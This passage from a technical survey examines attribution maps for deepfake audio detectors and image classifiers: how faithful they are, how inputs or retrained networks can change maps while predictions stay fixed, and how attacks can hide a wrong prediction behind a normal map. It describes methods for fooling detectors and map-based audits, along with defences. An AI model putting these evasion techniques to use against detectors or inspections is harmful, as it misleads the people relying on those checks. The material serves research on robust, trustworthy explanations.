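The paper compared these masks with maps from DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and AttnLRP. It left out Grad-CAM because the detector's internal features have no clear position on the spectrogram. Each method was given an F1 score, which combines the share of marked cells that are correct with the share of correct cells that the map marks. On the VocV4 collection, DeepSHAP scored 6.5 out of 100, GradientSHAP 7.3 and AttnLRP 8.3. On LibriSeVoc, they scored 4.2, 5.8 and 4.2, in the same order. If each map also marks 5% of the cells, as in the paper's illustrations, a random map would score about 5.

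These scores are poor, but the "ground truth" mask shows where the vocoder changed the sound, not what the detector used. A detector may rely on one artifact and ignore the rest, and a faithful map would then miss most of the mask. The same problem appears in the paper's alternative method, a diffusion model (which turns random noise into a picture step by step) trained to draw the masks. On VocV4, the version that matched the masks best saw only the spectrogram and had no access to the detector it was meant to explain. It scored 55.3, compared with 45.7 for a version that used the detector's internal activations.

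Two fakes made from the same genuine recording provide better evidence against the older methods. One vocoder left artifacts mainly at low frequencies and the other left them in the silence at the start, yet all three methods produced similar maps for both fakes. Grinberg and colleagues suspect that the maps reflect the content of the speech. The maps could still be right if the detector relied on the same evidence in both fakes. AttnLRP's settings may also have contributed to the similarity. The researchers chose $\gamma = 10$ for the convolutional layers because the resulting maps matched the masks best, but such a large value brings the rule close to z-plus, which can make maps insensitive to later layers.

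They also tested whether the maps were faithful to the detector, by keeping the fake's sound where the map was high and filling in the rest from the genuine recording. This avoids the unnatural gaps of an ordinary deletion test. On VocV4, the detector's decision stayed the same for 31% of recordings with the diffusion maps and for 8% with GradientSHAP, the best of the older methods. On LibriSeVoc, GradientSHAP did slightly better, with 12% against 10%, and scored higher on three of the four faithfulness measures. So although the diffusion maps matched the masks much better, they didn't consistently explain the detector better.

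### Silence, phonemes and the 2026 detectors

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, mapped what three detectors respond to and then tested the detectors themselves. All three are built on WavLM but use different classifiers (AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS). The maps were made with integrated gradients, using the average internal representation of genuine speech as the reference. Three researchers examined the highest-scoring parts of 100 recordings and concluded that AASIST relied mostly on silence and background noise, CA-MHFA on individual phonemes, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

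They then altered these features across the whole ASVspoof 5 test set. In one experiment, they replaced most of each silent frame's representation with the average for genuine silence. In another, they replaced the loudest phoneme frames with the average of their neighbours.

| Detector | Original equal error rate | Fakes accepted, silence replaced | Equal error rate, silence replaced | Equal error rate, loud phonemes replaced |
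|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 99.99% | 5.08% | 17.81% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.50% | 5.32% | 5.17% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 47.01% | 4.54% | 4.03% |

With the original decision threshold, replacing the silence made AASIST accept practically every fake and hardly affected CA-MHFA, as the maps had suggested. But AASIST's equal error rate, which is measured at a newly chosen threshold, rose by only about one point, because the scores of genuine and fake recordings had shifted together and the detector could still tell them apart. Silence therefore strongly influences AASIST's score but isn't its only evidence. If the threshold is fixed, shifting the score is enough for an attacker. The maps and this test also agree partly by construction, because both measure what happens when features move towards an average of genuine recordings.

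The results of the phoneme test fit the maps less well. CA-MHFA, the supposed phoneme detector, was unaffected, while AASIST's error rate more than quadrupled. The larger change for AASIST was in the share of fakes it accepted, which rose from 4.06% to 22.41%. This conflicts with Staněk and colleagues' suggestion that AASIST treated the edit as a sign of forgery, which should mainly have made it reject more genuine speech. The test replaced only the loudest frames, so it may have left intact many of the consonants, such as "s", that CA-MHFA's maps often marked. This could explain why CA-MHFA was unaffected.

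The three detectors share a pretrained network and have similar error rates, yet they responded very differently to the same change in the silence. This supports the objection to Shen and colleagues' study, because it shows that maps can disagree when the networks themselves differ. But Shen and colleagues' networks had the same architecture, so they probably differed less from one another.

*Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) describes earlier research that linked silence to detection without using maps. That research found that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019 have longer silences at the start and end than fakes. A model that used only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance, and trimming the silence substantially changed the error rates of trained detectors.

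Taylor and colleagues found that between 7% and 25% of their Grad-CAM scores fell on pauses and other non-speech, depending on the synthesis method. In the maps for the "genuine" class, the shares were about 25% and 7% for two synthesis methods that the detector caught about equally well. The synthesis method explained at most 13.5% of the variation in any phoneme's score, and with more than 680,000 recordings, even tiny differences between methods can be statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues have yet to remove the marked phonemes and measure the effect, so their results describe the maps more than the detector.

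Maps over time also can't show which frequencies matter. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) tested detectors on separate frequency bands, using mixtures of speech and environmental sound in which either could be fake. The pretrained network at the front of the detector, not the classifier behind it, determined which frequencies held the evidence. The paper also notes that overlaying a short non-speech sound on synthetic speech can reduce a leading detector's performance to near chance, and an attacker could do this without a map.

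## How maps can be changed while the prediction stays the same

Maps can mislead by accident, but people can also manipulate them deliberately. Someone who controls the input can alter it slightly to change the map without changing the prediction. Someone who controls the network can do the same by retraining it. An attacker can also force a wrong prediction while keeping the map normal, so a person who checks the map sees nothing unusual.

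### Steep slopes on a nearly flat surface

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) credits Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) with being among the first to show that small perturbations can change a map. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) then steered maps while penalising any change in the prediction.

Such attacks are possible because the gradient is a slope, and a surface can keep almost the same height while its slope swings. Suppose a network has the logit

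$$S = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200\,x_2).$$

The second term never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its slope, $2\cos(200\,x_2)$, ranges from −2 to 2. At $x_2 = 0$ the gradient is $(1, 2)$, so a gradient map marks $x_2$ as the more important pixel. Brightening $x_2$ by 0.0079, about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, changes the gradient to $(1, 0)$. This raises the logit by only 0.01 but removes $x_2$ from the map. A ReLU network can produce similar ripples from short straight segments.

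To find a perturbation that changes the map but not the prediction, an attacker measures the distance between the current map and the desired one and uses the gradient of that distance to reduce it. For gradient maps this requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, replaced the ReLU's sharp bend with a smooth curve during the search.

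DeepLIFT's map would be hard to manipulate in the example because, with a reference of $x_2 = 0$, it averages the slope over the whole distance and never gives $x_2$ a contribution larger than 0.01. But on trained networks, DeepLIFT maps change easily. Pesce and colleagues attacked Deep SHAP using only a network's predictions and maps. They took another image that the network confidently assigned to the original image's runner-up class, found the pixels with the highest scores in its map, and blended them faintly into the original image. The table shows results for their faintest blend on ImageNet photographs. The change is the total absolute difference between the two maps as a percentage of the original map's total, so it can exceed 100%.

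| Network | Share of positive features used | Change with the attack | Change with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| ViT-B16 | 80% | 120.5% | 59.0% |

The attack clearly beat noise on the vision transformer. On ResNet-18, it did worse than noise when it used few pixels and only modestly better when it used many. It also altered the images more than the noise did, measured by SSIM. The noise results are arguably more worrying for anyone who relies on these maps, because in the second row, noise that changed the network's confidence by less than half a percentage point changed the map by over a third.

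*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) reports a similar weakness in vision-language models based on CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Its grey-box attack, X-Shift, alters the heatmap without changing the prediction.

### Audio maps and the limits of hearing

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) tests Grad-CAM and LRP on three detectors of synthetic music. One, VGGish, is a convolutional network, and the other two, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) and SpecTTTra, use attention. The researchers altered 100 randomly chosen recordings from SONICS, a collection of real and synthetic songs.

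Their attack reduces the similarity between the old and new maps, and penalises both audible noise and any change in the predicted class. It relies on masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it. From the clean recording, the researchers computed the level $T(x)$ below which added noise should be inaudible at each time and frequency. The penalty is the average of

$$\max\big(0,\ 20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)| - T(x)\big)^2,$$

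where $\mathcal{F}(\delta)$ is the noise expressed in frequencies. Where the threshold is 35 dB, noise at 30 dB costs nothing and noise at 37 dB costs 4. For comparison, they ran a PGD attack on the maps that ignored sound quality, and an audio version of X-Shift that pushed the highest scores into a chosen irrelevant region.

No human listeners took part, so the evidence on audibility comes from software. ViSQOL, which rates quality from 1 to 5, gave the masked noise median scores of 4.15 to 4.89 on the three detectors, compared with 3.79 to 3.86 for PGD. PEAQ, which runs from 0 (no audible difference) through −2 (slightly annoying) to −4 (very annoying), was less favourable. The masked noise scored −0.41 on VGGish, but −2.00 on AST and −2.55 on SpecTTTra, where X-Shift did slightly better. The changes were near the limits of hearing on VGGish and probably audible on the two transformers.

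To compare the detectors, Kitłowski and colleagues gave each altered recording a fragility score,

$$\left(1 - \frac{C + O}{2}\right) Q,$$

where $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, $O$ is the overlap of their highest-scoring parts and $Q$ is the sound quality from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the predicted class changes. With a similarity of 0.6, an overlap of 0.4 and a quality of 0.9, it is 0.45. They then ranked the nine combinations of detector and attack for each recording, with rank 1 the most fragile. AST had a mean rank of 3.00, VGGish 4.17 and SpecTTTra 7.83.

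The paper reports these ranks and the quality scores but not the raw distances between maps, so it's unclear how far the maps moved, or whether AST, the most fragile of the three detectors, is very fragile. The ranks also combine Grad-CAM with LRP, and the paper doesn't include a comparison with random noise of equal loudness, even though random noise did surprisingly well against Deep SHAP on images. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than sparse classical and acoustic recordings, probably because it masks more noise.

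### The same predictions from an altered network

According to Pesce and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues (2019) added a constant shift to the input, which the network's biases cancelled. Suppose a network computes $S = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(1, 0)$. A second network receives the same input with 3 added to $x_2$, and has a bias of −3. Both networks output 2, but LRP-0 scores the pixels 2 and 0 in the first network and 2 and 3 in the second. DeepLIFT gives the same differing scores if the reference stays at zero, but its scores don't change if the reference is shifted too. The Grad-CAM map doesn't change, because the first layer's biases cancel the shift and every later feature map is the same.

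A change to the logits can mislead all three methods. If someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$ (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2021). For example, suppose the two logits are $2x_1$ and $x_1$, and both pixels are 1. The first class has a probability of 0.73. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits leaves it at 0.73, but the pixels' scores for the first logit go from 2 and 0 to 2 and 5. Now $x_2$ dominates the map although it has no influence on the probabilities. Similarly, adding the same amount to every class's weight for one feature map can make that feature map dominate a Grad-CAM heatmap. The usual advice to explain the logit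 instead of the probability therefore allows the map to change while the prediction stays the same.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, address this by explaining the class's logit minus the average of all the other logits. In the example this difference is $x_1$, with or without the added term. To test the method, they trained networks to highlight the border of every image, building on Heo and colleagues (2019), who had trained networks to produce misleading heatmaps without losing accuracy. On a task of telling real irises from several kinds of fake, one such network scored 0.977, compared with 0.972 for one trained on regions that people had marked as useful.

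They also fine-tuned four ImageNet networks in this way and compared heatmaps for 5,000 images before and after. The table gives the mean squared difference, for heatmap values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM (mean) | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Inception v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.148 |

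DiffGradCAM was much more stable than Grad-CAM on three networks but no more stable on ConvNeXt. The two methods gave nearly identical maps on the untampered networks, so switching to DiffGradCAM loses little. But Grad-CAM++, which explains a single logit, was about as stable as DiffGradCAM on the same three networks, so the softmax can't fully explain the difference in stability. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who trains the network to manipulate the DiffGradCAM map itself.

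A stable map may still be wrong, because fine-tuning can change which parts of the image a network uses. Piland and colleagues consider deletion tests unsuitable here because the manipulation targets the maps and does not change predictions on natural images. Covering the borders would still be a simple way to check whether the fine-tuned network now relies on them.

### A wrong prediction with a normal map

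Ordinary PGD changes the map of the predicted class, which could help a defender notice the attack. (The boxer heatmap that survived an attack in the Grad-CAM paper explained a class that the network no longer predicted.) Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that hides this sign by minimising

$$\ell\big(f(x), c_t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m(x) - m_t \rVert_2^2$$

within an $L_\infty$ budget. Here $\ell$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen class $c_t$, $m(x)$ is the current map, $m_t$ is the map the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

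The combined attack and PGD both produced the chosen class every time against Grad-CAM. The average difference per cell from the original heatmap was 0.07 with the combined attack and 0.22 with PGD. The attacker can also choose an arbitrary map. When Zhang and colleagues aimed for a randomly placed patch on CAM, the resulting heatmaps differed from the patch by 0.04 and from the original heatmap by 0.50. Gradient maps were harder to steer, differing from the patch by 0.10 and from the original map by 0.16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to follow the gradient to change the prediction while keeping the gradient intact. They expect the attack to extend to LRP and DeepLIFT but report no results for either.

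In theory, methods whose scores add up to the change in output limit this kind of deception. If an attack changes the logit by 15 and the reference stays the same, the scores in the two DeepLIFT maps must differ by at least 15 in total. Spread over the 150,000 values of a colour photograph, that is 0.0001 each, which is too small to see. Zhang and colleagues prove a related bound for integrated gradients and likewise warn that it may be too loose to prevent attacks.

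### Defences and their cost

One defence is to replace ReLUs with smoother functions such as softplus, which limits how fast the slope can change. If the defender does this only when computing the map, the map explains a slightly different network from the one that makes the predictions. To use softplus in the network itself, the defender has to train with it, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not give meaningful maps with softplus.

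SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. In the sine example, the average slope of the second term over an interval 0.1 wide is at most 0.2 instead of 2, because the term's value can differ by at most 0.02 between the ends. SmoothGrad requires one backward pass per copy and loses some detail. An attacker who knows about the averaging can also target the averaged map.

Comparing several attribution methods makes deception harder. Images that Zhang and colleagues made to fool CAM changed the gradient map nearly as much as ordinary PGD did (0.09 against 0.10), but they changed the maps from two other methods less than PGD did, so the deception partly transferred. An attacker could also optimise against all the methods at once, and maps from different methods disagree even when nobody has manipulated the image.

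A defender can also train the network to keep its maps stable. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train on adversarial examples and penalise differences between the Grad-CAM maps of the original and altered images. On the LabelMe photographs, this raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 4.2% with ordinary training to 55.7%, and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images. Training took 16% longer per epoch. They did not compare this with plain adversarial training, so it's unclear how much the map penalty contributed.

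Another part of their method pulls each map towards a greyscale copy of the image, used as a stand-in for the important regions. In a photo of a black dog on a pale floor, this would favour the floor. Leaving this part out gave the same accuracy under attack on LabelMe and higher accuracy on one set of wildlife photographs (62.4% against 55.3%). The only evidence that the maps became more stable is heatmaps for three images, under attacks aimed at the prediction, so it doesn't show that the training resists attacks on the maps themselves.

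A stable map can also work against the defender, because when an attack changes the prediction but not the map, the map helps to hide the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a map-drawing network to produce a visibly different map for an adversarial image.

### Decoy maps

A defender could use the same weaknesses to mislead attackers. A company that publishes a map with every prediction could add a shared term to all the logits, so that the maps highlight parts of the input that don't affect the probabilities. An attacker who followed such a map would waste their perturbation budget there. Accuracy wouldn't change, but honest users would get misleading explanations too.

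The trick wouldn't stop an attacker with white-box access who uses FGSM or PGD with the usual loss. That loss depends only on the probabilities, so the shared term cancels out of its gradient. An attacker who can only send queries could detect the decoy by changing the marked region and random regions by the same amount, then comparing how much the probabilities change.

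## What an attribution map measures and what an attacker needs to know

A map can mislead an attacker even if nobody has tampered with the network and the software has computed every score exactly. Each score describes the effect of one kind of change, such as replacing the input with a reference, but the attacker may only be able to make another kind.

### How the budget decides which score is useful

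The model $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3$ has an output of 1.1 at the point $(0.1,\ 0.9,\ 0)$. With a reference of zeros, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT both give the inputs contributions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0. The gradient, which measures sensitivity, is 2, 1 and 3, so it ranks the inputs in the opposite order.

Suppose an attacker wants to lower $f$. The table shows the largest fall that each input can produce.

| Allowed change | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
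|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 either way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Up to 0.1 either way, staying within [0, 1] | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Any value in [0, 1] | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Any value in [−1, 1] | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3 |

Which score is useful depends on the budget. In the first row, the best target is $x_3$, which has a contribution of zero. In the second, the best target is $x_1$, which neither the contributions nor the gradient ranks first. In the third, the falls equal the contributions, so the map is right. In the fourth, which uses the range of audio samples, the best target is $x_3$, as in the first.

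In a linear model, the fall is the size of the input's weight times the distance the input can move in the harmful direction. A contribution is the weight times the distance from the reference. The two agree when the reference is the most harmful value the attacker can set, so a DeepLIFT user could choose the reference to match the attacker's budget. With −1 as the reference for every input, the contributions are 2.2, 1.9 and 3, as in the last row. But an input with a negative weight would need a reference of +1, so the user must already know the sign of the gradient to choose the reference. LRP-0 has no reference, so it can't be adjusted this way.

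A black reference suits an attacker who can only blacken pixels, but it gives black pixels a score of zero, which would mislead an attacker with white stickers. Silent audio samples also score zero under LRP-0, although an attacker can change them in either direction. Grad-CAM multiplies by the activations, so a cell where no feature map is active scores zero, even if adding a pattern there would greatly change the logit. This matters most in targeted attacks, where the attacker may need to add evidence for a new class in an empty area.

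An attack can itself rank features by sensitivity. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a version of PGD whose steps are proportional to the gradient. They took the images on which this attack fooled the model and attacked the original versions again, changing only some of the features. Changing only the 30% of features that the first attack had altered most reduced accuracy to 16% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and 7% for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Changing only the other 70% left accuracy at 78% and 88%, respectively.

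This comparison has no random-location control, but the less effective group contained more than twice as many features, so the ranking clearly identified sensitive features. Rahnama and Tseng treat these features as an explanation of the prediction, but in the three-input model the same procedure would rank $x_3$ first, even though $x_3$ contributes nothing to the output.

### Redundant evidence

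An input may contain more evidence than a network needs. For example, the function $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1) + 0.4x_3$ adds a third input to the saturating function from the DeepLIFT section. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 1.4, and DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ contributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Inputs set to zero | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0.4 |
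| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 |

An attacker who can erase only one input should choose $x_3$, which has the lowest score, but one who can erase two should choose $x_1$ and $x_2$. LRP-0 gives the three inputs 0, 0 and 0.4, so it ranks $x_3$ first, which is right for one erasure but wrong for two. No single ranking suits both attackers, because the value of erasing $x_1$ depends on whether the attacker also erases $x_2$.

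Redundancy in the training data causes a further problem for transfer attacks. Suppose every training recording is mono but stored as stereo, so the left channel $x_1$ and the right channel $x_2$ contain the same values. Networks that compute $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ then give identical outputs on all the training data. Lowering only $x_1$ by 0.1 lowers their outputs by 0.2, 0 and 0.1. An attacker whose own network uses only the left channel would get a correct map of that network, but perturbing the left channel would not change the output of a target that uses only the right.

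*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such collinearity no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. This may partly explain why Shen and colleagues found low agreement between maps from retrained speech networks.

Scoring features in groups can help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that per-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that grouped scores can avoid this problem. In the saturation example, a score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together would show that erasing both lowers the output by 1. The attacker would still have to know which inputs to group.

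### Maps that go stale

An attribution map describes the input before the attack, but each change an attacker makes can shift the evidence to other features. Suppose a max-pooling layer outputs the larger of two inputs, $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.8$. LRP gives $x_1$ a relevance of 0.9 and $x_2$ none. The attacker may lower the inputs by a total of 0.5.

| How the attacker spends the budget | Final inputs | Output |
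|---|---|---|
| All on $x_1$, as the original map suggests | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Half on each input | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Recomputing the map after each small step | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |

Lowering $x_1$ by more than 0.1 has no further effect because $x_2$ then determines the output. An attacker who splits the budget evenly does better than one who keeps following the original map.

PGD avoids this problem by recomputing the gradient at every step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, point out that the gradient's direction can change between steps, so an attack's path is often curved. Their attribution method adds up the gradients along this path, which makes the attack part of the explanation. They don't measure how quickly a map becomes outdated. An attacker could also recompute an LRP or DeepLIFT map after each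 step, but that takes a backward pass, as the gradient does.

### Exact explanations and counterexamples

Some explanations have a proven connection to adversarial examples. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, whatever values the other features take, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction.

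They prove that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature. If some pair did not conflict, an input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different answers. The full list of explanations therefore determines the full list of counterexamples, and vice versa. This is a form of hitting-set duality, because each counterexample has to "hit" every explanation by changing at least one of its values.

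Their running example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. There are two explanations for "yes":

- the restaurant is partly full, and the estimated wait is at most an hour;
- it is the weekend, prices are not in the top category, and the estimated wait is at most an hour.

The estimated wait appears in both explanations, so raising it above an hour is enough to change the answer. Changing how full the restaurant is breaks only the first explanation, so an attacker must also break the second, by either moving the visit to a weekday or raising the prices. This gives three counterexamples in total. Ignatiev and colleagues get an adversarial example for a particular customer by taking the nearest counterexample and leaving all other features as they were.

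Later work applies the duality to single inputs. An explanation is then a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the prediction. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature belongs to some explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation.

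A contrastive explanation identifies features an attacker can change to alter the model's prediction. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that if the explanation contains $k$ features, an adversarial example exists within an $L_0$ budget of $k$, meaning it changes at most $k$ features. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves the duality between explanations and adversarial examples for inputs within a fixed distance of the original, so it also covers attackers limited to small changes.

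Counterfactual explanations, which give a nearby input with a desired different prediction, are closer still to attacks. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that both can come from solving the same problem,

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y\big),$$

where $d$ measures the change to the input, $d'$ measures how far the output is from the desired answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Such an explanation does show an attacker what to change, but it is an altered input and not a heatmap.

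### Why heatmaps do not inherit the duality

A heatmap gives each feature one number, while the duality concerns sets of features. Consider two networks with three inputs that are each 0 or 1. One outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1 (AND), and the other outputs 1 if at least one of them is (OR):

$$f_{\text{AND}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2), \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

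At $(1, 1, 1)$ with a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives every input a contribution of 1/3 in both networks. But changing any one input flips the AND network's output, while flipping the OR network's output requires changing all three. LRP-0 distinguishes the two networks, giving each input a score of 1 in the AND network and 0 in the OR network. However, the scores of 0 don't show that changing all three inputs together would flip the OR network's output.

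Both patterns occur in the research on exact explanations. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) gives a classifier with a single explanation made up of three features, where changing any one of them can alter the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a network that distinguished handwritten fives from sixes. They reduced the images to black and white and let only 20 pixels of a five vary. Keeping any one of these pixels black guaranteed the answer "5", so there were 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, so an attacker would have had to change every one of them to alter the prediction.

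Heatmaps also lack the guarantee the duality depends on. If someone proved that a map's ten highest-scoring pixels alone determined the prediction, every adversarial example would have to change at least one of them. Ordinary maps have no such proof, so an attack may succeed by changing only pixels outside the marked area. Even with the proof, the attacker wouldn't know which of the ten pixels to change, or how many.

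Exact explanations also take a lot of computation to find. The algorithm of Ignatiev and colleagues generates a candidate explanation and uses a solver to check whether it guarantees the prediction. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input with a different prediction, which the algorithm reduces to a counterexample and uses to improve the next candidate. Both the solver's check and the search for a smallest candidate are NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

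This procedure finds inputs that change the prediction before it finds explanations, so an attacker who could run it would have little need for the explanations. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing contrastive examples first is often more efficient than searching directly for the smallest explanations.

### When contributions are no better than guessing

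Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what a score reveals about the effect of changing a feature within a limited range. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the references,

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X),$$

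where $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $X$ is drawn from the references. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, have both properties.

An attacker might use the score to decide whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output. The attacker has a lowest chance of being right among models where the output rises, and another among models where it falls. By the theorem, if the method is complete and linear, these two chances add up to at most 1, which flipping a coin already achieves. The same limit applies to any two behaviours the attacker might want to tell apart, such as "this pixel has an effect" and "this pixel has none".

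Two functions of one input show why:

$$u(x) = x, \qquad v(x) = 1.5x - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.8).$$

Both $u$ and $v$ equal 0 at the reference $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 for both. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 changes $u$ to 0.9 but $v$ to 1.1. An attacker who can change $x$ only slightly and wants to lower the output therefore has to lower $x$ for $u$ but raise it for $v$. Setting $x$ to 0 lowers both outputs to 0, so the score is still right for an attacker who can move $x$ all the way to the reference.

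The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the range of changes under study and that the model is flexible enough to change slope between the two, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. It concerns only complete and linear attribution methods, and what can be inferred from their scores about changing a feature. Sarpong and Commey's summary is broader than this, saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

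The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce functions like $v$. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a result about averages. They prove that for functions of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable references, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, if $n = 2$ and the references average 0 with a mean square of 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. They have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

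They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether the scores had predicted the direction of the effect and whether it would be large. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method, including the gradient, performed close to chance.

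Gradient attacks can succeed despite the image result because they change thousands of pixels together. If a gradient pointed the right way for only 55% of the pixels in a photograph, and all the pixels had effects of similar size, an attacker who followed it would still get a tenth of the largest possible shift. The experiment tested ten sampled pixels per image, one at a time, so it is more relevant to an attacker who can change only a pixel or two.

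### Which of the three methods the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss Grad-CAM, LRP or DeepLIFT in their theorems, so their definitions have to be checked against each method.

DeepLIFT is complete on networks that don't multiply activations, but it isn't always linear. The networks $f$ and $g$ from the DeepLIFT section compute the same function in different ways. A network that computes $x_1 + f - g$ therefore always outputs $x_1$, but at $(3, 1)$ the Rescale rule gives the inputs 2.5 and 0.5, so $x_2$ gets credit although it has no effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as independent of how a network computes its function, which this example contradicts. The theorem's argument still applies to DeepLIFT, because one can build the misleading models with a separate branch for each input. Each input's score is then the change in its own branch, as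 in $u$ and $v$.

LRP-0 is linear on ReLU networks, where it equals gradient times input, but it is not complete when the network has biases. This incompleteness helps the attacker, because LRP-0 gives $x$ a score of 1 in $u$ and −1 in $v$ and so shows the right direction for a small change. LRP-0 is complete on networks without biases, but their outputs can't change slope in the way the theorem requires.

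The z-plus rule fails the linearity condition. For $x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 1)$, a linear and complete method with a zero reference assigns 3 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$, while z-plus assigns 2 and 0. Being outside the theorem is no advantage here, because the z-plus map doesn't show that raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which isn't complete and doesn't score individual input features. However, the averaging error described earlier can still make Grad-CAM highlight a region that lowers the class's logit.

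The plain gradient isn't complete either. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it can reliably separate features that matter from those that don't if the changes are small enough, though how small depends on the network. Complete and linear methods have no such guarantee even for tiny changes, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves near a distant reference.

### What extra queries can repair

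An attacker can avoid relying on the score by making the change and observing the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest version, which tries $n$ random values of one feature within a range of length $\delta$. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input. A rise of height $\varepsilon$ then has to be about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so the chance that at least one of the values falls on it is

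$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The test never gives false positives, and if the rise takes up a tenth of the range, 22 queries find it with just over 90% probability.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels that may each change by 5%, with $L = 1$, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 queries to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability. Testing every combination of pixels in a photograph this way is impossible.

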